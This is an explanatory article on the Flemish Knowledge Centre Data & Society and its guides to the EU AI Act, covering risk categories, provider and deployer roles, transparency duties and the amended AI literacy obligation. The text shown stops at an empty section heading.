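# The Knowledge Centre Data &amp; Society's explainers and legal analyses of the EU AI Act

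## The centre, its readers and the law it explains

The Knowledge Centre Data & Society (in Dutch, Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij) is a publicly funded centre in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium. It explains the legal, ethical and social aspects of artificial intelligence to companies and policymakers, and one of its main subjects is the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The centre, which neither makes nor enforces that law, writes short guides for organisations that need to find out whether the Act applies to them and, if so, what they have to do.

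### Origins and partners

The centre exists because of a Flemish government plan. In spring 2018 the region's Department of Economy, Science and Innovation (EWI in Dutch) hired the consultancy PwC to compare Flanders with other countries on AI, and in July the department presented the results to 130 people from government, universities and business. The resulting AI policy plan, the Vlaamse Regering's *Vlaams Beleidsplan Artificiële Intelligentie* (2019), funds basic research and helps companies adopt AI. Its third strand combines training and public outreach with work on the legal, ethical, democratic and socio-economic aspects of AI. The centre belongs to that strand, according to the Vrije Universiteit Brussel's web page *Knowledge Center Data & Society*. The minister responsible for the plan argued that debates about ethics tend to dwell on possible harms and miss the opportunities, and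 that developers should therefore consider ethical questions while they are still designing a system. The cautionary example was an HR tool at Amazon that gave discriminatory results.

The plan dates from 2019, though sources differ on the month. Global Trade Alert's *Belgium (Flanders): Launch of action plan for the development of artificial intelligence* (2019) gives 22 March as the launch date, while Departement EWI dates the government's decision to May. Both give a budget of EUR 32 million a year. *Knowledge Centre for Data and Society* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, lists 2019 as the centre's start year and EWI as its funder. Hilde Crevits, the Flemish minister of innovation, opened the centre on the VUB campus. Computable, an IT news site, quoted her as arguing that Flanders, Belgium and Europe can make a difference against the great powers through ethical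 frameworks for digital innovation.

The EUR 32 million covered the whole plan, including research, so it doesn't show what the centre costs. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* puts the plan's budget at EUR 35 million by 2024 and still lists the centre among the initiatives that carry out the plan.

Three existing university research groups run the centre. Two of them, imec-SMIT at VUB and imec-MICT at Ghent University, study media and how people use technology. Both have ties to imec, the Flemish research institute for chips and digital technology. The third is CiTiP, the Centre for IT & IP Law at KU Leuven. CiTiP presumably provides the legal expertise, although the centre lists its partners without specifying their tasks. The Flemish plan ruled out new legal entities and called for work through existing organisations, which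 probably explains why the centre is a partnership rather than a separate institute.

Early descriptions of the centre put ethics first. *Action Plan AI*, another entry in the OECD database, mentions ethical issues and skills as the planned centre's subjects. Departement EWI's *Plan van aanpak voor de in 2023 geplande evaluaties* (2022) cites a ministerial policy note for 2019–2024 that describes the centre's job as shedding light on the ethical aspects of AI. The AI Act did not yet exist in 2019. The centre's 2026 description of itself lists the legal aspects before the ethical and social ones.

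### Readers

VUB's page and the OECD entry both list the centre's intended users as Flemish companies, policymakers, regulators and citizens. The centre expected to reach some of them through umbrella organisations. It would supply these organisations with guidelines and "teach the teacher" programmes, and they would pass the knowledge on through their own channels.

Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij's *Vacature jobstudent*, a 2026 job advertisement for students, names only business and policymakers as the centre's target groups, a narrower list than the older one. But the same advertisement later says the centre offers tools, reports and events to companies, government, civil society and citizens. CPDP's *Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij*, a profile on the website of a data protection conference, also gives the wider list. The shorter list therefore seems to reflect an order of priority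 rather than a decision to drop anyone. Citizens now meet the centre largely through amai!, a programme that informs the Flemish public about AI and involves people in developing new applications. Regulators are the only group from the older list not named in either newer text.

Businesses are clearly the main readers of the AI Act material. The guides address "your organisation", and there is demand for them. The centre cites the AI Barometer, a Flemish monitor of AI use, which found that 58.8% of Flemish companies used AI in 2025, and adds that many of them struggle with a lack of knowledge and with the rules. The centre helps policymakers in a different way. *Geef je AI-principes een ruggengraat*, a blog post, describes the centre's work with UNESCO and the Flemish government's own AI expertise centre towards a shared view of AI governance within that government. When the centre marked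 its first five years, the programme VUB published included a session on practical tools for implementing the AI Act and another on how Belgium should organise the supervision of AI.

### What it publishes, and in what form

The centre's shortest format is brAInfood, a series of illustrated information sheets that each address one question. Its stated purpose is to offer short, accessible information about AI. On 26 August 2026 the centre published a *brAInfood* timeline of the AI Act (2026), showing organisations when they must meet each duty. A *brAInfood* on AI literacy (2026), published on 15 September, covers the skills staff need to use AI well.

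The Knowledge Centre Data & Society's older sheet, *How is the AI lifecycle regulated?* (2024), is a grid. Its columns are the stages of an AI project (design, development and deployment), and its rows are bodies of law: contract law, the AI Act, data protection, and a catch-all row that includes copyright, patents and liability. A developer who is about to collect training data can read down the first column to find the licences, copyright rules and privacy rules to check. The AI Act fills three of the twelve boxes, and a company that complies with it in full can still infringe someone's copyright. The centre notes that the list is not exhaustive and covers only the regimes it considered highly relevant.

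Information sheets (*informatiefiches*) cover a single provision in more depth. The sheet on the Act's AI literacy duty, *De verplichting van de AI Act m.b.t. AI-geletterdheid in 4 vragen* (29 August 2026), explains what the duty is, how to meet it, who supervises it and what the penalties are. The accompanying web page gives the old and new wording of the article, so readers can compare the centre's paraphrase with the law. The centre uses its labels loosely, filing this publication as an information sheet but calling it a tool in the introduction.

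The tools proper are procedures that an organisation works through for its own case. *AI Act transparantievereisten*, a guide to the duty to be open about the use of AI, has three checkpoints:

1. Does the AI system fall within the scope of the Act at all? For this the guide sends the reader to another of the centre's tools, *De EU AI Act in 6 stappen* (the EU AI Act in six steps).
2. Which transparency duties apply, given the organisation's role? For each possible duty the reader asks whether it applies, whether there is an exception, and what to do in practice.
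3. Does the information that the organisation gives people meet the general conditions?

The second checkpoint takes the most work because one system can trigger several duties, and the reader has to assess each separately. A manager can learn from a brAInfood sheet that a rule exists, but a tool like this one should give them an answer for a particular chatbot, or at least a well-defined question for a lawyer.

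The centre also offers practical training. *Twee opleidingen over verantwoorde AI in de praktijk in het najaar* announces a three-day, in-person course in Dutch for November 2026, in which professionals follow one case through the whole life of an AI project and apply legal and ethical checks at each stage. It also announces an English-language course at KU Leuven, in which the centre is involved. This course combines online self-study with four shorter meetings and focuses more on how an organisation as a whole should handle AI. The centre gives single sessions too. *Terugblik Flanders AI Forum 2026* describes "AI Act made simple", a session the centre ran at the forum in Mechelen on 20 October 2026. Participants worked out whether the Act covers them and in which role, and received a checklist of first steps. The slides are online.

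Anyone can download the sheets and tools for free. They are in Dutch, and the four 2026 publications above (two brAInfood sheets, the information sheet and the transparency guide) are also available in English.

The terms for reuse have become stricter. The January 2024 sheet has a CC BY 4.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, translate, adapt and sell the material as long as they credit the centre. CLAIRE, a European network of AI researchers, has copies in both languages on its website. The AI literacy brAInfood and the transparency guide, both from 2026, have a CC BY-NC-ND 4.0 licence, which allows sharing with credit but forbids commercial use and the distribution of altered versions. This affects the original idea of reaching companies through umbrella organisations. A trade federation may forward the new guide to its members unchanged, but it needs the centre's permission to circulate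 a version rewritten for bakeries or law firms.

### Guidance without legal force

None of this material is legally binding, and the OECD database classifies the centre as a non-binding "public awareness" initiative. The sheets may look official because public money and three universities support them, but the centre has no power to grant approval, investigate or fine. An organisation's obligations depend on the text of the Act, the authorities that enforce it and, in a dispute, the courts. When the OECD wrote its country note on Belgium, the federal economy ministry was coordinating the Act's implementation there, a different level of government from the Flemish department that funds the centre.

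Following a sheet therefore does not excuse a company that breaks the law. The sheet may help to show that the company made an effort, but little more. The centre is open about the uncertainty, at least in places. It introduces the information sheet on AI literacy by saying that there is no clear-cut answer to how an organisation complies.

### The AI Act in brief: providers and deployers

The AI Act is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. A regulation applies directly in every member state, so a company in Ghent has duties under the Act without a Belgian law that copies it. In the Dutch text of the Act, the Europese Unie (2024) justifies common rules by noting that some member states were already considering national laws on AI, and that differing laws could fragment the internal market and make businesses less certain of their legal position.

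The Act sorts AI systems by risk and divides the duties in each category among different roles. These include importers and distributors, but two others matter most to the centre's readers.

A **provider** (*aanbieder*) is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A **deployer** (*gebruiksverantwoordelijke*) is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private purposes.

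If a firm sells software for ranking job applicants and a supermarket chain uses it to hire staff, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The firm is still the provider if a contractor wrote all the code, because it had the system developed and sells it under its own name. The HR officer who clicks through the rankings is not a deployer, because the officer works under the chain's authority. The applicants have neither role, although the system affects them most. Broadly, the provider is responsible for how the system is built and documented, and the deployer for how it is used.

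An organisation's role depends on what it does, and one organisation can be both provider and deployer of the same system, as the centre points out in its transparency guide. The software firm is both if it ranks its own applicants with its own product. Roles can also change. Under Article 25 of the Act, a supermarket chain that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market takes on the provider's duties for it.

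The centre does not always name these roles consistently. In the English version of the January 2024 sheet, the deployer must enable people to exercise their rights over their personal data. The same sentence in the Dutch version, *Hoe is de AI-levenscyclus gereguleerd?* (2024), puts the duty on the developer (*ontwikkelaar*). Data protection law uses neither term and places the duty on the "controller", the party that decides why and how to process the data. In the example, that would normally be the supermarket chain. The Dutch page for the 2026 timeline uses *leverancier* (supplier) and *gebruikers* (users) in places where the Act uses *aanbieder* and *gebruiksverantwoordelijke*. Readers who are unsure which role a passage concerns can refer to the Act's two terms.

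The Act took a little over three years to become law:

- **21 April 2021:** the European Commission publishes its proposal.
- **December 2023:** the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reach a political agreement in negotiations with the Commission (the "trilogue").
- **13 March 2024:** Parliament votes in favour of the text.
- **21 May 2024:** the Council adopts it.
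- **12 July 2024:** the Act appears in the EU's Official Journal.
- **1 August 2024:** the Act enters into force.

The Act's duties apply in stages after its entry into force, and a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of them. The date on a publication therefore matters a good deal. The January 2024 sheet appeared after the political agreement but two months before Parliament's vote, so the centre could not yet cite a final text from the Official Journal. The timeline and the literacy sheet of August 2026 describe the Act as amended.

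## From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 text: risk categories and general-purpose models

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 and the Act that followed three years later both set stricter rules for AI systems that could do more harm. The Knowledge Centre Data & Society put this into one sentence of its January 2024 brAInfood sheet, *Hoe is de AI-levenscyclus gereguleerd?* The English version names four categories: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. The Dutch version calls the first category *verboden* (prohibited), which is clearer because it states the consequence.

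### The four categories

The sheet is too short to include examples or the legal test behind each category. The tests below come from the adopted text, *Verordening artificiële intelligentie* (2024), by the Europees Parlement en de Raad.

| Category | Legal test | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Article 5 lists the practice | Scoring people on their social behaviour and treating them worse for it in an unrelated setting |
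| High risk | Article 6: the system belongs to certain regulated products (Annex I) or has a listed use (Annex III) | Software that ranks job applicants |
| Limited risk | Article 50 attaches a transparency duty to the system or its output | A customer service chatbot |
| Minimal risk | None of the above | A spam filter |

Article 5 bans practices rather than technologies, so the exact description of each practice matters. BIPT, the Belgian telecoms regulator, gives "social scoring by authorities" as an example of a prohibited system. That matches the proposal by the Europese Commissie (2021), which would have banned the practice only for public authorities and those acting for them. The adopted article has no such limit, so an insurer or a landlord can also violate it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the 2026 amendment added new prohibited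 practices, so a list copied from the 2024 text is incomplete.

Explainers use the terms "limited risk" and "minimal risk", but the articles of the Act define no such categories. RTR, the Austrian regulator, describes limited-risk systems as those whose risk can be minimised through transparency. The centre's transparency guide starts from the same kind of cases, namely chatbots and text or images that an organisation makes with AI. The European Commission explains that the Act has no rules for minimal-risk systems, and that the great majority of AI systems in use in the EU fall into this group. Saying there are no rules is slightly too strong, since the duty on AI literacy in Article 4 does not depend on a system's risk category.

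The categories also overlap, which is a bigger problem. Lexgo, a Belgian legal news site, points out that a system with transparency duties can also be high-risk. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores their answers has to meet the high-risk requirements, and the applicants must know that they are talking to a machine. Someone who reads the centre's sentence as an instruction to pick one of four categories would stop checking too early. Gil Gasiola's *Rebuilding the pyramid* argues that the Commission's risk pyramid fails to classify systems comprehensively, and instead uses a binary decision diagram, a chain of yes-or-no questions. *De Europese AI-verordening* (Meuwese and Wolswinkel, 2024) also calls the Act more complex than a pyramid, and traces much of the complexity to changes that lawmakers made in response to criticism of the 2021 proposal. The centre's 2026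 transparency guide avoids the problem by making the reader check each duty separately.

### The two routes into high risk

The first route runs through products. Annex I lists EU product safety laws, for instance those on toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it meets two conditions:

1. The system is itself a product under one of those laws, or is a safety component of such a product.
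2. That law requires an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale.

Software that looks for fractures on X-rays is normally a medical device that needs an outside assessment, so it is high-risk. A product doesn't meet the second condition if the product law lets the manufacturer do the whole assessment alone. Section B of Annex I covers other products, including cars and aircraft. Most of the Act's requirements don't apply directly to these products, so lawmakers have to add them to each sector's own rules.

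The second route depends on what the system is for. Annex III covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- access to essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Within each area, the annex covers only the specific uses it names. It lists software that grades exams, for example, but not software that draws up school timetables. BIPT's example of "applications in healthcare" is therefore too broad, and healthcare is not one of the eight areas. Diagnostic tools usually fall under Annex I and systems that rank emergency patients by urgency under Annex III, but a program that plans a hospital's appointments would normally fall under neither.

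In the 2021 proposal, every system with an Annex III use was high-risk. The negotiators added an exception, Article 6(3), for systems that pose no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a human has already completed, detect patterns or deviations in earlier decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepare for an assessment. A tool that only spots duplicate job applications could qualify, but one that ranks the applicants could not, because it profiles people and Annex III systems that do so are always high-risk. A provider who relies on the exception has to document the reasoning before putting the system on the market.

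The January 2024 sheet doesn't cover the two routes or the exception, so readers could learn from it what a high-risk system involves, but not whether they had one. The deadline also depends on the route and is later for Annex I products than for Annex III uses.

### What the January 2024 sheet asks of a developer

The software firm from the earlier example, whose system for ranking job applicants is high-risk under Annex III, goes through the three phases in the sheet's grid.

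In the design phase, the firm defines the problem and collects its data. Under the AI Act, data for a high-risk system must meet quality criteria, and the centre mentions relevance and completeness. Beyond the Act, the firm also has to check the licences and terms for the data, any existing model it builds on and the computing power it rents. CVs are personal data, so the firm needs a lawful basis under the GDPR, may collect no more than it needs, and has to respect the purpose for which people supplied the data. Training on copyrighted texts requires the rights holders' permission unless an exception for text and data mining applies. Data from a regulated profession may come with a duty of secrecy.

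During development, the firm trains and tests the system. The AI Act box lists risk management, technical documentation, transparency, record keeping and human oversight, followed by "etc." In the contract row, the centre advises the firm to settle who owns the code and datasets, including whatever subcontractors and employees produce. Under data protection, it recommends a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a study of the risks to people's data, and asks the firm to build privacy into the design and default settings. The remaining box covers patents and technical standards.

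**Implementation.** Before the system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. The firm may also have to register it in an EU database and meet transparency duties. Afterwards, the firm must correct the system if it doesn't comply, and should expect complaints from people the system affects. It also needs terms and conditions for its customers and a position on output that infringes copyright. The data protection box includes the restrictions on automated decisions, which matter a good deal for a tool that can lead to a job application being rejected.

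The grid's main strength is that it puts the licence and ownership questions early, when a firm can still change its data source or contracts cheaply. But the centre places the DPIA too late, in the development phase. The GDPR calls for the assessment before processing starts, and a firm that followed the columns strictly would already have collected and prepared personal data from thousands of CVs in the design phase.

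In the sheet, the centre describes the rules without judging whether Parliament, the Council or the Commission had the better argument in the negotiations.

### How the sheet compares with the adopted text

No final text was public when the centre published the sheet. JD Supra, a site for law-firm commentary, reported after the December agreement that the text would follow in late January or early February 2024, and that press releases were the best guide until then. This excuses some vagueness, but the sheet should still have warned readers that the AI Act was not yet law. The centre labels the AI Liability Directive a proposal but writes about the AI Act as if it were already in force. A company that read "must" in January 2024 could have concluded that it was already in breach, although Parliament had yet to vote and the first duties were a year away.

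Most of the Act's requirements in the grid survived into the final text. Articles 9 and 11 to 14 cover risk management, record keeping, documentation, transparency and human oversight, and the grid's "etc." must refer to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in Article 15. The adopted Article 10 is softer on data quality than the word "completeness" suggests. It requires data to be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible", a qualification the 2021 proposal lacked. The centre writes that "several" high-risk systems must undergo a conformity assessment, which is too mild. The adopted Act requires one for high-risk systems as a general rule, with a carve-out for the cars, aircraft and other products in Section B of Annex I. The ranking firm must therefore complete an assessment, although it may do so itself.

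The centre's choice of the word "developer" matters more in Dutch than in English. In the Dutch sheet, the *ontwikkelaar* (developer) must correct a non-compliant high-risk system, while the English sheet correctly uses "providers". The developer and the provider are often the same company, but not when a contractor writes the code for a firm that sells the system under its own name. If they read only the Dutch sheet, each could reasonably think the other was responsible for the correction. The Dutch term for provider, *aanbieder*, had been available since the Commission's 2021 proposal. Readability is a fair reason to prefer "developer", since people in software companies apply the word to themselves, but a one-sentence definition would have solved the problem.

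The fundamental rights impact assessment is a more serious case. This is a study, before first use, of whom a high-risk system could harm and what the organisation will do about it. The centre writes only that certain systems may need one, without specifying who does the work, in a column about development and on a sheet whose introduction addresses developers. Article 27 puts the duty on deployers, and only on some of them:

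- public bodies
- private organisations that provide public services
- organisations that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance

So a supermarket chain that buys the ranking software doesn't have to do the assessment, while a city council that buys the same software does. The law firm VdA's *Beyond the AI Act* (2026) therefore covers the assessment in its questions on deployment.

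There is a good reason for this division. *Overzicht van grondrechtenbescherming in de AI verordening* (2025), a Dutch overview of the Act's protection of fundamental rights, argues that no checklist can capture that protection and that an assessment must always consider a concrete system and its effect on people. The developer of a general recruitment tool doesn't know which jobs a city will fill with it or who will apply. The developer can still help, because Article 27 allows a deployer in similar cases to rely on an assessment the provider has already made. But a deployer can't learn of the duty from the sheet, and lack of space doesn't explain the omission, because only the word "deployer" was missing.

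The sheet's single sentence on the AI Liability Directive is out of date, but this is the easiest of the sheet's problems to forgive. The Commission proposed the directive in 2022 to help people who claim damages for harm involving AI. *Overzicht wet en regelgeving digitale producten en diensten* (2023), from the Dutch AI coalition NL AIC, describes it as a reversal of the burden of proof when a system does not demonstrably meet the applicable standards. The centre's description is closer to the proposal, and refers to rules on the disclosure of evidence and presumptions in favour of the person claiming damages. The defendant can still rebut such presumptions. The proposal was still pending when the sheet appeared, and in July 2024 Euronews reported that the incoming Parliament would work on it. Nobody could have expected the centre to foresee that the Commission would withdraw it in 2025.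 The EU has since also replaced the product liability directive that the centre cites, and the new one expressly treats software as a product.

### General-purpose models

The sheet also leaves out general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT. These models needed their own rules because a system's risk category in the 2021 proposal depended on its intended purpose. That works for a program built to grade exams, but a language model can grade exams, write advertisements and summarise medical files, and its developer may not know what customers will use it for. Meuwese and Wolswinkel list the lack of rules for generative AI among the criticisms that led lawmakers to change the proposal.

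The Council made the first of these changes in its position of 6 December 2022, which included a new Title IA on AI systems that can be used for many different purposes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*. Under the plan described in the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), some of the high-risk requirements would also apply to such systems when they could end up in high-risk uses, and the Commission would work out the details later. The trilogue deal of 9 December 2023 instead included obligations for "foundation models", another name for large general-purpose models, according to SwissCore's *Agreement reached on Artificial Intelligence Act*. In the final text, the duties apply to the model itself, regardless of what anyone later builds with it.

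They come in two layers. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation on the model and its training, and give it to the authorities on request
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

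The first two duties don't apply to models that are released under a free and open-source licence and have public weights and other key details, unless they pose systemic risk. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (Veale and Quintais, 2026) summarises the rules as transparency towards downstream users and regulators, plus obligations on intellectual property.

The second layer covers models with systemic risk, whose capabilities are so advanced that problems could spread widely through the EU. Providers must also test these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack.

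Article 51 has a numerical test for this second layer. The law presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

where the parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and the tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations and stays below the line. Doubling both figures gives 2.4 × 10²⁵, well above it.

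Crossing the threshold creates only a presumption. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable. Compute is easy to measure and a provider can estimate it before training begins, but it is an indirect measure of what a model can do, and a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. Article 51 therefore lets the Commission adjust it. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, see in the rules a shift from reactive to proactive regulation, but doubt whether they are enforceable and will remain adequate over time. In the journal *Computerrecht*, de Weerd (2025) finds the law unclear on more basic questions, including which models count as general-purpose and what kinds of risk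 can be "systemic". It is also unclear how the bans in Article 5 apply to general-purpose systems, since a general chatbot might manipulate a vulnerable person even though nobody designed it to.

None of this fits into the four risk categories, which apply to systems. The Dutch interior ministry's guide, *AI verordening Handreiking AI systemen* (Ministerie van BZK, 2025), covers general-purpose models and those with systemic risk in separate chapters, after the ones on prohibited and high-risk systems. If the ranking firm builds its product on another company's language model, the other company has the duties for the model and the ranking firm has the high-risk duties for the product.

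The centre could have known about these rules in January 2024, because JD Supra had already reported them, including the stricter regime for systemic risk, in its summary of the December press releases. Leaving out the model providers' own duties is still defensible on a single sheet, since few Flemish companies train models on that scale. Many more build on someone else's model, and the centre had them in mind when it told developers to check the licence terms of "existing models". One more line in the same column could have told those readers that the supplier of a general-purpose model will have to give them documentation, which they will need to prepare their own.

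## What providers and deployers must do: transparency, AI literacy and contracts

Article 50 of the AI Act, on transparency, and Article 4, on AI literacy, apply to most organisations that read the centre's guides, even though these organisations will never train a language model or sell a high-risk system. They are more likely to run a chatbot, make pictures with AI and employ people who use AI tools without much training. The centre published a guide to each article in 2026. It also studies the less common duty to put the right terms in contracts with the suppliers of a high-risk system.

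### Who has to disclose what

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission justifies it by citing the risk of misinformation, fraud and impersonation, now that people find it harder to tell AI output from human work. In *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, Kovalchuk (2026) expects the rules to help, but not to deal with foreign interference or political division by themselves. In practice, a company or town hall needs to find out which of the duties apply to it.

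| Situation | Who has the duty | What they must do | Main exception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A system interacts directly with people | Provider | Design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI | This is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person |
| A system generates audio, images, video or text | Provider | Mark the output in a machine-readable way | The system only helps with standard editing or barely changes the input |
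| A system recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric data | Deployer | Inform the people exposed to it | Some lawful uses against crime |
| Someone uses AI to make a deepfake | Deployer | Disclose that the content is artificial | Lawful uses against crime; lighter rules for art and satire |
| Someone publishes AI-written text to inform the public on a matter of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that AI wrote or altered it | A human reviewed the text and someone has editorial responsibility |

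The provider's two duties concern the system's design, while the deployer's duties arise from a particular use, which the provider often can't foresee. For example, the maker of an image generator doesn't know whether a customer will use it to draw a cartoon or fake a photograph of a riot.

The Act's definition of a deepfake is wider than the everyday one and can include pictures with no faces in them. It covers AI-made or altered images, sound and video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic.

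### The three checkpoints, applied to a municipality

The transparency guide from Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij, by Sabra Ibnouthen and Sultan Erdogan, has three checkpoints. Suppose a Flemish municipality puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about passports and waste collection. It also publishes a news item about its market square, with a picture that an employee made using an AI tool.

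The first checkpoint is whether the Act covers these systems, and the centre has a separate six-step tool for checking this. A chatbot that offers a menu of buttons with prewritten answers only follows rules that people wrote, so it probably isn't an AI system under the Act. A chatbot that runs on a language model is one, and so is the image tool. According to Lexgo, the deployers with transparency duties include public authorities, so the municipality isn't exempt as a public body.

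At the second checkpoint, the municipality has to work out its role and then go through the possible duties one at a time.

If the municipality bought a finished chatbot from a software company, it is the deployer, like the bank in Lexgo's example that puts another company's chatbot on its customer portal. The software company is the provider and must design the chatbot so that residents know they are talking to a machine. According to the European Commission's FAQ on Article 50, this duty applies only if the system meets four criteria. One is that its design allows a genuine two-way exchange, so an online form that collects data and sends an automatic confirmation doesn't qualify.

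The software company could argue that the exception applies because everyone recognises a chatbot. That argument would be risky on a municipal website, where some residents rarely use such tools and the chat window may look just like one staffed by a clerk. The company could avoid relying on the exception by adding a short notice, at almost no cost.

The chatbot also generates text, so in principle its provider has to mark the output in a machine-readable way as well.

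The Dutch government's *Transparency rules for AI systems now in force* (2026), by Digital Government, tells public bodies more simply that an organisation with a chatbot on its website must, in certain circumstances, make clear that it uses AI. This is sound practical advice, since residents will complain to the town hall and not to the software company. But it blurs the division of duties in Article 50, which makes the provider responsible for the chatbot notice. The difference matters when a municipality writes its contract, because it can demand a notice that the supplier is already legally required to build in.

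If the municipality commissions a chatbot from a developer and launches it under its own name, it becomes the provider. It is also a deployer because it uses the chatbot. The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 cover such double roles, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

For the picture, the municipality is the deployer of the image tool, and its duty depends on what the picture shows. A drawing of a smiling rubbish bin needs no label, because nobody would mistake it for a photograph. A realistic image of the existing square, full of people at a market that never took place, probably meets the definition of a deepfake, and the municipality must disclose that it is artificial. An impression of the square after a planned renovation is harder to classify, because it resembles a real place but readers who know that the work hasn't started won't take it for a photograph. If a caption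 says that the image is artificial, the municipality complies however the image is classified.

The provider of the image tool has to mark the file, whatever the picture shows. The centre mentions a transition period until 2 December 2026 for certain systems already on the market before August, so a picture from early autumn may lawfully lack the mark. The municipality must label a deepfake whether or not the file has the mark.

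Many municipalities have a communications agency handle their pictures, so it may be unclear who the deployer is. According to Lexgo, the municipality remains the deployer if the agency works under its responsibility and control, but the agency becomes the deployer and has to comply if it is free to decide whether and how to use AI for the job. A municipality that never discusses AI with its agency may therefore have passed the duty to it without either noticing.

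The employee might also have let a chatbot draft the news item. Plans for a public square are plausibly a matter of public interest, so the municipality would have to disclose the chatbot's use unless someone reviewed the text and the municipality or a person takes editorial responsibility for it. A municipality that has an official check every item before publication should easily qualify for this exception.

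The third checkpoint concerns the form of the information. According to the design agency Ergomania, the Act says that people must get the information no later than the first interaction, and that it must stand out from its surroundings and meet accessibility requirements. The chatbot's notice therefore belongs in the chat window before the resident types a question, in a form that a screen reader can read aloud, and the picture's label belongs next to the picture. A sentence in the website's general terms would come too late for most visitors, and few would find it.

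Ergomania puts the maximum fine at EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, which make up much of the centre's audience, the Act sets the maximum at the lower of the two amounts. Each member state decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined, so the municipality's exposure depends on Belgian law.

The guide follows a similar order to the Commission's guidelines, which, according to Addleshaw Goddard, start with the roles and cover the form of the information in a separate section. The guidelines run to 51 pages, so a small organisation will find the centre's version much easier to start with. Neither document settles disputes, although Lexgo expects national authorities to use the non-binding guidelines as their main reference. A lawyer whom Pinsent Masons quoted on the draft guidelines warned of litigation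 over disclosure and expected the EU's highest court to decide whether the Commission had read Article 50 correctly. A careful reader of the guide could still be wrong about the borderline cases above, such as the picture of the renovated square.

### The literacy duty, before and after the amendment

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 covers the providers and deployers of any AI system, including a translation tool that a single employee uses for internal notes. It therefore reaches further than the transparency duties, which Lexgo calls by far the most widely applicable section of the Act. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm.

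The first of the four questions in the August 2026 information sheet from Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij is what the duty is, and the Digital Omnibus changed the answer.

The original Article 4, which applied from 2 February 2025, required organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as possible, a sufficient level of AI literacy. The new version requires them to take measures to support the development of AI literacy. Both versions cover staff and anyone else who operates or uses AI systems on the organisation's behalf, which can include temporary workers and contractors. Organisations must still take into account what these people already know, how they will use the system and on whom.

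In recital 8 of *Digitale omnibus inzake AI* (2026), the Europees Parlement en de Raad write that they made the change because strict obligations to guarantee a sufficient level of AI literacy did not suit every type of provider and deployer, and burdened smaller companies in particular. The Commission and the member states now have to help by offering training, information and ways to exchange good practice. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states' representatives, will recommend common objectives for that work.

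The centre concludes that AI literacy remains an obligation, but a best-efforts one (*inspanningsverbintenis*), which in Belgian law means a duty to make a reasonable effort rather than to achieve a result. The amended text supports this conclusion because it still requires organisations to take measures but doesn't specify a level of knowledge. An organisation is therefore in breach if it does nothing, even if its staff are well informed, but not merely because some staff learned little from sensible training.

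But the centre makes the change look somewhat larger than it was. Its summary of the old article mentions the sufficient level of literacy but leaves out the words "as far as possible", which already made the duty one of effort. The lawmakers simplify in the same way in recital 8, where they describe the old article as a duty to guarantee literacy. The change did remove the target level. A supervisor could previously have asked whether an HR officer knew enough to use a recruitment tool, and whether the employer had done what it could to bring the officer to that level. Now the supervisor can ask only what the employer did to help.

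The centre also concludes, correctly, that employers have no duty to measure or evaluate their staff's AI knowledge systematically. The old wording didn't require this either. But an employer can't take people's knowledge and experience into account without having some idea of them. A short conversation or questionnaire before a training course would probably be enough, and an exam afterwards is optional. For employers that want to go further, the centre has a separate publication on measuring AI literacy in an organisation.

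Third, it warns that deployers of high-risk systems must still assign human oversight to people with the required competence under Article 26(2), despite the relaxed wording of Article 4. Article 26(2) also requires these people to have training, authority and support, which the centre's one-line summary leaves out. In the supermarket chain that ranks applicants with AI, the HR officer in charge of oversight must understand the rankings and have the power to overrule them. A chain that sent everyone to an introductory course could satisfy Article 4 and still break Article 26(2). The centre writes that this rule continues to apply in full. Its content is unchanged, but the centre's wording is confusing about timing because the amendment that relaxed Article 4 also postponed the high-risk duties.

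### Meeting the literacy duty, and who checks

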